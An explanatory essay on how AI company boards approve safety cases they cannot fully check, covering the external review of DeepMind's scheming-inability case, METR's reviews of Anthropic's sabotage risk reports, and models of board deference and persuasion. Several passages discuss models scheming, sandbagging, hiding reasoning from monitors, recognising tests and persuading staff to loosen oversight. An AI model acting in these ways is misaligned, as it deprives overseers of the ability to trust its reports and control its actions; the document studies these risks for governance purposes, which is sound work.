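# How boards approve safety plans they cannot check

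## Safety cases and the boards that approve them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The companies that build them increasingly put the decision to train or release one to a committee, which may be a panel of staff, a group of the company's directors or, as in some older industries, a government body. Whoever wants to go ahead gives the committee a written argument that doing so is safe enough. Most members could not have written this argument, and most could not test it, but they still have to vote on it.

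*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case, a term engineers use, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The proposer is the team or company that writes the case and wants approval. An approving board is any committee that must consent to a risky step or can stop it by objecting. Checking a case means testing whether its claims, inferences and evidence hold, which is different from confirming that people followed a procedure.

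### A small example

Suppose a company wants to sell access to a new model over the internet for one year, keeping the model on its own servers. Criminals might use it to break into computer networks. A very short safety case might run as follows.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Selling access to this model for one year does not create an unacceptable risk of a major cyberattack. |
| Sub-claim A | A model that cannot break into a well-defended test network without expert help adds little to that risk. |
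| Evidence for A | Written judgements from named security experts, with the method they used |
| Sub-claim B | This model cannot break into such a network without expert help. |
| Evidence for B | A test report: the model failed in all 40 attempts. |
| Defeater of B | The testers gave the model poor tools, and with better ones it might succeed. |

The pattern is what Buhl and colleagues call an inability argument: the developer sets a threshold at some dangerous ability and shows that the model falls short of it. They count four components in any safety case. The objective is the safety standard the proposer has to meet, here "no unacceptable risk". The scope is the conditions under which the case holds, here one year of access to a model on the company's servers. If the company published the model for anyone to copy and modify, it would need a new case. The evidence is the expert judgements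 and the test report. The fourth component, which people tend to leave out, is the argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes it as a rule that bridges the gap between what we know or assume and the claim under investigation. In the example, the rule is that a model is safe enough to sell in this way if it lacks the ability in sub-claim A. Sub-claim B is that this model lacks it.

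A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a step of the case. If the one in the table is true, the test report is still accurate, since the model did fail 40 times. But the failures no longer support sub-claim B, and without B the top claim lacks enough support. The company could respond by repeating the tests with better tools, building in a safety margin or narrowing the release. The doubt is realistic. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because later improvements in the software around the model can let it do more.

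### Why AI developers took up safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal adoption of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Developers in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally proved safety by showing that a design obeyed specific rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not push developers to assess the safety of their systems as a whole. Safety cases made developers responsible for that assessment. A developer must now argue that the system is safe, and reviewers start by assuming that it is unsafe.

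Safety cases have a fairly clear appeal for AI because nobody knows with much confidence which rules would make a frontier model safe, any rules would go out of date quickly, and developers hold most of the relevant knowledge. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both wrote safety cases into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an aspiration. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

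Buhl and colleagues concede that, despite the wide use of safety cases, there is little empirical evidence that they work, although practitioners mostly think they do. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely rubber-stamp a conclusion. They also complain that AI researchers treat the safety case largely as a justification for release, written once the model exists. By contrast, an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, and test results are only one part of its safety case. A board that first sees the case when the model is finished can refuse release, delay it or attach conditions, but the developers have already made the choices that shaped the model.

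### Who decides what on the way to approval

Buhl and colleagues describe a three-step process in which the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer examines it, and the decision-makers receive it. At a large AI company, more parties take part, and they do not all answer the same question.

The proposer chooses the safety case's claims, scope and line of argument, and often its objective too if no regulator has set one. It therefore shapes much of the outcome before anyone else reads the case.

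Internal reviewers decide what to recommend. Their job is to check whether the sub-claims imply the top claim and whether the evidence supports the sub-claims, and ideally to repeat a few of the tests. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group has this role. At Google DeepMind, several internal councils review the company's response when a model reaches an alert threshold, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025).

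Executives decide whether to go ahead, and with which safeguards. Under OpenAI's governance framework, the company does not deploy a model if the residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) exceeds acceptable levels. If the risk is acceptable, the company writes down why and lists the foreseeable conditions that might undermine this reasoning.

A committee of the board of directors decides whether to let the executives' judgement stand. Depending on the company's rules, the committee can either give consent or only oversee the decision. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. The word "may" leaves unclear which determinations reach the committee. Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for escalating high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust,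 a separate body that appoints some of its directors.

Outside assessors judge particular claims. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to the company's commitments under a White House accord. Apollo's brief, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces, consists of four claims:

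- training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not bring such subversion out;
- the models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Any of these could serve as a sub-claim in a safety case. OpenAI still decides separately whether to release a model.

A government body's power over a safety case can range from a full veto to only receiving a copy. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve the safety case before it licenses a facility. At the weaker end, Buhl and colleagues describe a regime in which the regulator receives safety cases and learns from them but cannot restrict a release. OpenAI's governance framework provides for model reports under California law and the European Union's code of practice, but it includes no step where a public authority approves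 a release. Late in 2026, the company's leaders proposed that developers prove their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses a set capability limit. They did not say who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play, as the Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### Skill, time and access

According to Buhl and colleagues, a capable review body has expertise in frontier AI and risk assessment, the capacity to review a case in depth, powers to gather information, and access to the model. A board can therefore fail to check a case because it lacks skill, time or access, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

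Three people could accept sub-claim B despite the defeater about poor tools, each for a different reason. A director with no technical background may not think of it because she doesn't know that tools affect a model's test results. A colleague who does know may think of it only on the evening before the vote, when there is no time to repeat 40 tests. An outside expert with two free months may think of it at once but be unable to test it, because the company will not let him run the model. The director would have needed technical knowledge, the colleague more time, and the outside expert access to the model.

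A board that lacks the necessary skill needs someone who has it, either as a member or as an independent assessor, a person or body outside the proposer's chain of command who checks the case and reports on it. The other members then have to rely on that person sensibly. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) distinguish direct grasp from warranted deference. A decision-maker has direct grasp of part of a case if she can reconstruct and defend it herself. If she cannot, her deference is warranted when she understands what that part does in the case and can state why she trusts the people who produced it. One traditional reason for trust was that nobody could write a good safety case without understanding the system. Barrett and colleagues think AI-generated documents weaken this reason, because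 a text can now look coherent even if people understood little of the system when producing it. They propose testing decision-makers, for example by having them defend the case without automated help, but have not yet studied how practical or effective such tests are.

A board that has too little time to review a safety case needs a different schedule. Barrett and colleagues describe growing pressure to move fast, which reduces scrutiny. Adding another expert to the board will not help much if the papers arrive two days before the launch. Nuclear regulators commonly comment on early drafts while the developer is still building the case, which spreads the work over the life of the project. A board could also refuse to let a launch date determine when its review ends.

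Some reviewers lack access because they have no right to it. Directors can in principle demand whatever they want to see, but an outside assessor gets only what its contract allows, and a government body only what the law allows. OpenAI's new assessors may receive model checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in training), source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. But Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, carried by Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist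 for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI's proposed capability limits would also be hard for outsiders to check. They would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and InfoCom notes that outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published because they come from internal code.

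Choosing different reviewers would not easily fix all of this. An internal safety team knows the model well but works for the proposer. Buhl and colleagues point out that a more independent reviewer, such as an ethics board, may have less time and less hands-on experience with the models.

### What a single vote decides

The minutes may record a board's approval of a release as a single "yes", but the board is answering at least three questions: whether the argument is sound, whether the company followed its own process, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

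Only judging whether the argument is sound requires technical expertise. Somebody has to know how strongly 40 failed attempts suggest a lack of ability, and what else could explain them.

Whether the company followed its process is a matter of comparing records with rules. A careful lawyer or auditor can establish that the tests took place, that the internal reviewers saw the results and that the right people signed. The company in the example could pass such an audit without a blemish and still have tested its model with poor tools. Buhl and colleagues make a related point about safety frameworks, the policies in which developers set out how they will manage risk: showing that a developer kept to its framework does not amount to a safety case until the developer also explains why keeping to it avoids unacceptable risk. (Whether the process was a good one to begin with is a technical question,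 and it belongs with soundness.)

Deciding whether a risk is acceptable means judging what is worth risking, and for whose benefit. Feakins and colleagues explain that in established safety practice, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. The British standard is that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, so the owner may stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Engineers can estimate the cost and the gain, but they have no special authority on what counts as disproportionate. The size of harm that deserves attention is also partly a choice, and no experiment could show where to draw the line. OpenAI's governance framework, designed to meet legal requirements, covers risks of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its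 own policy for the most serious risks, "severe harm" starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues would give regulators and users, as well as developers, a say in how much residual risk to tolerate.

A lay board cannot leave soundness to the engineers and judge only acceptability, because its view of acceptability depends on an estimate of the risk, and that estimate is only as good as the argument behind it. Buhl and colleagues give the example of an objective that the yearly probability of an event killing at least 1,000 people stay below one in ten million. Suppose the proposer reports a figure just under that limit, but a director thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, in which case the true probability could be one in a thousand. Her own estimate should then be about 0.99 × 10⁻⁷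 + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or roughly one in 100,000, which is a hundred times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from her doubt about the argument.

She does not have to understand everything in the case to deal with this. Barrett and colleagues suggest that decision-makers keep a register of what they do not understand and note whether the decision depends on each entry. She may not need to understand how the test network works inside, provided she has good reason to rely on the result. But the decision does depend on how hard the testers tried to make the model succeed. If she does not know that, Barrett and colleagues would have her find out, defer to someone for reasons she can state, or treat the gap as grounds for not deciding yet.

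## What it takes to check a safety case

Six outside reviewers spent three months on a single AI safety case. In it, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) that each reviewer gave about one day a week, for a total of roughly four person-months. The team knew safety engineering, machine learning and AI testing, although some members had never worked on a safety case before. The reviewers had only what DeepMind had published, except that DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

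DeepMind's argument has two premises. The first is that a misaligned model (one with goals its developers did not intend) would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing, and situational awareness is the ability to know what one is and where one is running, and to use that knowledge. If both premises are true, it follows that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned, so the reviewers worked mostly on finding out what the premises meant and whether anything supported them.

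### The steps of the review

The reviewers first tried to establish the scope of the safety case, which was unclear. In its diagram of the argument, DeepMind claims that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but in the text it mostly discusses harm through scheming, which is narrower. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use inside DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the case when it released Gemini 2.5 or had written it purely as research.

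Next they needed a system model, a map of the system's parts and of who controls them. DeepMind had not published one, so they drew their own, with eleven components. These included the software that assembles prompts, the memory, the tools, the monitors and the people who approve actions. DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. That is a problem for the safety case because the other parts can give the system abilities the model lacks on its own. For example, a system that keeps notes between sessions can build up knowledge of its surroundings that a one-session test would miss.

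The reviewers then worked out risk pathways, the ways the system could cause severe harm. In one, an engineer lets a coding assistant change the settings of a live service. A colleague approves the change because the automated checks pass, and under normal load the new settings bring down cloud computing for hospitals, airlines and payment firms. The model needs neither stealth nor situational awareness to cause this outage, and it isn't scheming. DeepMind could therefore fairly say that the safety case was never about such accidents, but then the main claim should not cover them.

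To check the logic, two reviewers each went through one branch of the argument claim by claim and criticised each other's work. They listed 20 defeaters. One is that DeepMind requires the model to lack only one of the two abilities, which is enough only if severe harm requires both. If either ability could be sufficient alone, the model would have to lack both. The reviewers thought either might be sufficient, because someone could put the information that a stealthy model lacks into its prompt, and a model that lacks stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight.

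DeepMind had itself published ten of the 20 defeaters, including the possibility that a model might act too fast for human overseers. It believed the case would still hold for the near future, but it did not estimate the remaining risks from these defeaters or explain why they were acceptable.

Then came the evidence. For each claim, the team asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. One can write this as a ratio, P(E | C) / P(E | not C), where C is the claim and E the evidence. A ratio near 1 means that the evidence hardly bears on the claim. The reviewers thought any actual numbers would be too subjective, so they used grades instead. The model's poor results gave moderate confirmation that it lacked high-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, and only weak confirmation that it lacked the kind of stealth that would matter in real use.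 Situational awareness received the same pair of grades. Nine of the eleven tests of it turned on the same trick, noticing that a task is impossible until one edits a configuration file, so the team counted about three distinct tests. A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and DeepMind had not ruled this out. (The two people who did the weighing found it a good discipline but did not find its outputs directly useful.)

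The last step was to write counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. One was against the tests and another against the reliance on human oversight. DeepMind's own results supported the second. In one experiment, models swayed people's decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without detection. A third was about missing evidence, since DeepMind offered evidence about the model but none about the company, such as how it controls changes to a model after testing.

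### Two accidents as counter-examples

The most concrete objection was to a claim supporting the first premise, that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind inferred from this that an AI under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as the best humans to cause such harm. Its diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" as support, but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a brief assertion that companies' oversight of their employees had worked well enough in the past.

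Two accidents show that someone with access to a powerful channel, such as software updates or automated trading, can do great damage without hiding anything if the ordinary controls fail. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

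Only CrowdStrike meets the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, since Knight Capital lost less than $500 million. Both incidents were honest mistakes, so they are only indirect evidence about an AI that intends harm. Still, the CrowdStrike incident refutes the claim as DeepMind worded it. It also weakens the inference to AI, because if one bad change can pass ordinary controls by accident, an AI whose sabotage looked like a mistake might not need exceptional stealth. DeepMind could repair the argument by naming the controls it had in mind and showing that they would stop such a change.

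The reviewers could not judge that, because DeepMind had not published how its oversight works or who can shut a model down. In older safety-critical industries, they would also have received a log of hazards, a target for reducing each risk and an estimate of the risk left over. If DeepMind had these, it had not made them public, so the reviewers could not assess the remaining risk or how much confidence the main claim deserved.

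The reviewers concluded that the published case fell well short of what a deployment decision would need, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. That standard is harsh if DeepMind meant the case as research, and the reviewers say the gaps are typical of the field. They also praised DeepMind for setting out its argument so clearly, which made the criticism possible.

### What a first reading found

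Before the structured work began, each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down doubts. Together, these notes contained many of the concerns that the team later developed, and the reviewers could already see that the case was incomplete. Reviewers with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety engineering noticed more problems.

The first reading even turned up some significant points that the next six weeks of structured review did not pursue. One was that the case addressed whether the model could scheme but not whether it was inclined to. Another was that the case treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing, when a model might have it in part.

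The structured work mostly turned suspicions into findings. A reader may suspect that eleven tests are too few, but has to go through them to discover that nine are nearly the same. The comparison is loose, though. Barrett and colleagues give no counts, and the team had studied the review method the week before the first reading, so even that reading drew on some training. Robin Bloomfield, a co-author, also helped to develop the method, known as Assurance 2.0, and nobody tested it against another method.

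The team writes that, with closer contact, it could have rejected the case on grounds it found very early and asked for the missing documents before doing anything else. A few experienced people may therefore quickly find a good reason for a board to send a case back, but they would need much longer to satisfy themselves that a case holds.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, one of the four organisations that later signed agreements with OpenAI, had much better access when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. In a risk report, a developer sets out the risks of its models and why it judges them acceptable. METR has published three reviews: *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Sabotage here means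 a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe.

| Subject | Dates | Private material | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, test data, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February to 4 March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible |
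| Claude Opus 4.6 automating research | 6 March to 27 April 2026 | Internal review, monitoring results, survey questions and details of follow-up | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence in the report inadequate |

METR published no staff hours, so only the calendar time is comparable: about ten weeks, three weeks and seven weeks.

In the 2025 review, private questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had relied partly on the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. This claim is less reassuring if training penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, because the model may have learned to leave them out and still act on them. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions of this kind, and Anthropic first replied that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated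 and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. An earlier version of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor ones.

METR still disagreed with Anthropic on some points. It thought Opus 4 might follow bad aims by something like instinct, without reasoning about them in writing, and might recognise tests and behave better in them. METR considered this unlikely to matter much, partly because the model was not very capable. It also could not verify some things, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the new model than into its predecessor.

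By 2026 the disagreements had grown. METR again worried that the model, now Opus 4.6, could recognise tests, and marked itself "uncertain" on whether it could hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. Its other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic also privately told METR about methodological problems in an experiment on covert sabotage. The model had probably done worse at sabotage than reported, which was mildly reassuring, but the problems made METR think it slightly more likely that other experiments had undetected problems too.

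Anthropic's main evidence on the limits of Opus 4.6 was a survey of 16 employees, who were asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had also stated in its March review that all five changed their answers, and corrected this only in the spring, after Anthropic shared more details. The lowest answer available in the survey was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

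METR (2026) writes that it would likely have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests, and because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that the model was automating any key field of research. A board that votes before release cannot have evidence from public use.

Anthropic had the power to veto publication of both 2026 reviews but did not use it. A developer with such a veto could keep a damning review from readers, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

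### The effort set against a board's time

Suppose a committee of five directors has to decide on a safety case. Each spends eight hours on the papers, and they discuss the case for two hours. Anyone who knows a particular board can replace these assumed figures.

- The DeepMind review took 6 people × 13 weeks × 8 hours a week = 624 hours.
- The committee spends 5 people × 10 hours = 50 hours.

The committee has about 8% as much time as the reviewers. To match them, each director would need to spend 125 hours, or around 16 working days, on one case about one kind of risk from one model.

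The comparison overstates the time a review needs, because the reviewers spent part of theirs learning the method and reconstructing documents that DeepMind could have given them. But if an experienced team with those documents needed only a quarter of the hours, it would still spend 156, three times the committee's total. The comparison also understates the gap, because the reviewers divided the work, while five directors who all read the same papers do not get through five times as much material. The 624 hours also covered only one round of comments, with no second review after a reply from DeepMind.

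Reading alone could use up the committee's day. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi. At three minutes a page, a director would need 9.3 hours to read it once, which is longer than the committee's day. At two minutes a page, she would finish in 6.2 hours and have less than two hours left to check anything.

### How much expert readers miss

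More time and expertise would help, but experts miss a great deal too. The best evidence comes from medical journals, where researchers have planted errors in papers and counted how many the reviewers found.

For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight, and 16% of them commented on none. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor making reviewers sign their reports improved detection.

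*What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008) reports a larger trial with 607 reviewers at the same journal. Schroter and colleagues sent out three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors, and trained some of the reviewers along the way. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training made only a small difference.

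If six reviewers each had a 29% chance (2.58 in nine) of spotting a given error, and worked independently, all six would miss it with probability 0.71⁶, or about 13%. The real figure is probably higher for a subtle error, because errors that are hard for one expert to see tend to be hard for the others. This is a reason to choose reviewers with different backgrounds and to have them read separately before they talk, as the DeepMind team did.

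A team that spends months trying to prove a safety case wrong should catch more errors than journal reviewers, who usually spend hours on a paper and are not trying to prove it wrong. No one knows how many more, but a developer could find out by planting a few errors in a case before sending it for review.

### Whether anyone can check present AI safety cases

Some critics doubt that reviewers can do much with AI safety cases as companies now write them. Feakins and colleagues, the safety engineers who warned of "paper safety", point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by their record in other industries. That record supports AI safety cases only if they use the methods that produced it, and Feakins and colleagues think too many of these methods are missing. In one published sketch, for instance, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence,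 with no argument to explain why the evidence is enough. A reviewer can confirm that the test results are accurate but has no reasoning to examine. The DeepMind reviewers found the same gap in the case they studied.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence of what one already believes. An author whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for signs that it is. Critics often cite as an example the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost in 2006.

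Two details in the AI reviews fit her charge. DeepMind cited a paper by Ngo and colleagues to support the claim that severe harm requires situational awareness, but left out the paper's discussion of failures that do not require it. Anthropic asked follow-up questions only of employees who gave alarming answers to its survey, and a heading on the form referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. Neither detail proves bias, but a neutral investigator would have handled both differently.

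The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt would rather have developers concentrate on collecting evidence, because he thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already requires developers to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

Other defenders accept that the bias exists and try to build opposition into the method. Under Assurance 2.0, authors and reviewers search for doubts about the case, called defeaters, until no credible one remains that could change the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues also adopted Leveson's own remedy, in which reviewers try to show that the system is unsafe. Giving reviewers this task looks more promising than leaving the search to the author. DeepMind published ten defeaters of its own case and kept its conclusion, whereas Anthropic changed its report after outsiders asked awkward questions.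 These examples are few, however, and an author who wants to look open-minded can always list some doubts.

Even without the bias, tests can establish only so much. If a model fails a dangerous task in all n independent attempts, a reviewer can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is below about 3/n. For the model that failed 40 times to break into a test network, that limit is roughly 7%, and it applies only under the conditions of the test. The DeepMind reviewers note that systems capable of severe harm typically have to show a probability of failure of around one in a billion. By the same formula, showing this would take about three billion trials without a failure. They conclude that tests of a model's behaviour cannot support such a case alone and that developers need other kinds of evidence, for example about how they designed the system and how well their controls work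 in practice.

Tests meant to show that a model can't do something also stop being useful once models pass them. Anthropic turned to a staff survey because Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of its autonomy tests. METR believed that harder tests could still have established an upper limit on the model's abilities, and recommended that Anthropic build them.

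## Why a board says yes to a plan it cannot check

In his 1957 satire *Parkinson's Law*, the British historian C. Northcote Parkinson describes a finance committee that approves a $10 million atomic reactor in two and a half minutes. It then spends forty-five minutes on a $2,350 bicycle shed for the clerks, and may save $300. Parkinson's "law of triviality" is that the time a committee spends on an item is inversely proportional to the money involved. Farnam Street's *The Original Parkinson's Law and The Law of Triviality* reprints much of the scene.

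Parkinson invented the committee, and his figures don't fit his law. The reactor costs about 4,000 times as much as the shed, but the committee discusses the shed only 18 times as long as the reactor. The useful part is his account of why each member keeps quiet.

Four of the eleven members, including the chairman, do not know what a reactor is, and three more do not know what it is for. They cannot ask without revealing this. Only two members have any idea what a reactor should cost. One of them, Mr Isaacson, says he would have preferred other contractors, and the chairman replies that it is rather late to call in new advisers when the committee has already paid for advice. The other, Mr Brickworth, distrusts the round price and wonders whether an oil company once sued one of the consultants. But to object, he would first have to explain what a reactor is to people who would never admit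 they did not know, so he has no comment. The chairman asks whether anyone else wishes to speak, hears nothing and takes the plan as approved.

The chairman treats silence as assent, although nobody has called the plan a good one. Most members are silent because they understand too little, and Brickworth is silent because his colleagues do. A company that hopes to solve the problem by putting one expert on its board should worry about him. He has the knowledge, but using it would cost him effort and embarrass the others, and hardly anyone in the room could tell whether he was right. (He may also hope that somebody else will speak first, which game theorists call a volunteer's dilemma.)

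The blogger John D. Cook explains the law by saying that people are more likely to join a discussion of things they understand. Parkinson writes that the members also feel uneasy after the reactor vote and want to show that they are contributing. Similarly, directors of an AI company who cannot follow the argument for a model's safety could still ask who signed the test report and whether the internal reviewers met on the right day. These are fair questions, and spending an hour on them would make the directors feel diligent, even though they had not assessed the safety argument.

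### Formal and real authority

Economists have an explanation in which everyone behaves sensibly. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A board can have formal authority while its managers have real authority. The board could always overrule them, but it won't if they know much more than it does and want roughly the same things.

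In their model, a principal and an agent choose among projects whose payoffs neither knows at first. Here the principal is the board and the agent is the proposer. By making an effort, the board learns the payoffs with probability E, and the proposer learns them with probability e. If the board knows the payoffs, it picks its favourite project and gains B. If only the proposer knows, he recommends his own favourite, from which the board can expect αB, where α measures how far their interests agree. Leaving aside the cost of its effort, the board can expect to gain

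EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Suppose the board has a 10% chance of understanding the options, the proposer has a 90% chance, and α is 0.7. The board's own knowledge contributes 0.1B. Following the proposer when only the proposer understands the options contributes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7B, or about 0.57B. If the board acted only on what it understood, it would lose most of its gains, so it approves what the proposer recommends. In 81% of cases, the proposer's favourite goes ahead because the proposer recommended it.

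Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority towards the proposer, and several are familiar from AI companies. An overloaded board has less time to learn about each project. An urgent decision leaves no time to investigate. Superiors intervene less when several of them must all agree first. Aghion and Tirole also mention that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report.

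They do not see all this as a defect, because a proposer who expects the board to leave him alone has more reason to look for good projects. He may also share more of what he finds, since he does not fear that the board will use it against him. A board that starts checking everything could therefore hear less from proposers, though this drawback is smaller where the board has the right to demand documents and test results.

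The model assumes that the proposer's favourite project is, on average, better for the board than doing nothing, which is why an uninformed board should approve it. That assumption may not hold for a plan that could kill people. Let G be the gain from approving a safe plan, L the loss from approving an unsafe one, and s the probability that the plan is safe. Approval is worthwhile only if sG is at least (1 − s)L. If the loss is nine times the gain, the board needs to be at least 90% confident that the plan is safe. If the board knows only that 70% of such plans are safe, it should refuse them all.

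### What an approval tells an outsider

Suppose an outsider also believes that 70% of a company's plans are safe, and then hears that the board has approved one. She can weigh the vote as the DeepMind reviewers weighed test results. If the board approves every plan, approval is equally likely for safe and unsafe plans, so her confidence that this plan is safe stays at 70%.

Her confidence barely rises if the board is only slightly discerning. If the board approves 99% of safe plans and 90% of unsafe ones, her confidence rises to 72%. If it approves 99% of safe plans and only half of the unsafe ones, her confidence rises to 82%. A board that refused one in five plans at random would look strict, but its approvals would be as uninformative as those of a board that never refused.

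The vote can still settle who is legally responsible, and a proposer who expects questions may prepare more carefully. But if the board simply follows the proposer, its approval gives a reader no reason for confidence beyond the proposer's own judgement.

### How an honest test can win approval for unsafe plans

A board that demands 90% confidence will ask for evidence, and the proposer usually gets to produce it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much someone in that position can gain without lying.

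Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must report the full outcome of his investigation, but he chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask expert witnesses. The investigation that gets him the most convictions incriminates all the guilty defendants and three in seven of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, half of them innocent, even though she knows how he designed the investigation.

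The same steps work for safety. Take 1,000 plans, of which 700 are safe, and a board that approves a plan only if it is at least 90% confident in it. Without a test, the board refuses them all. With a perfect test, it approves the 700 safe ones. The proposer wants more approvals, so he designs a test that every safe plan passes and that a share q of the unsafe plans also pass. After a pass, the board's confidence is

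P(safe | pass) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3q).

This reaches 0.9 only if 0.7 + 0.3q is at most 0.7/0.9, or about 0.778. So q can be at most about 0.26, and the proposer chooses that maximum.

| Result of the test | Safe plans | Unsafe plans | All plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, and the board approves | 700 | 78 | 778 |
| Fail, and the board refuses | 0 | 222 | 222 |

The board approves 78% of all plans, including 26% of the unsafe ones. The proposer cannot get more plans approved with any other test, because at least 90% of approved plans must be safe and only 700 plans are safe.

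In the earlier example of a model that might break into computer networks, the proposer could tune the test by choosing how good the model's tools are. With excellent tools, every dangerous model would break in and be caught. With slightly worse tools, about a quarter of them would fail to break in and would pass as safe, though the report to the board would be accurate in either case.

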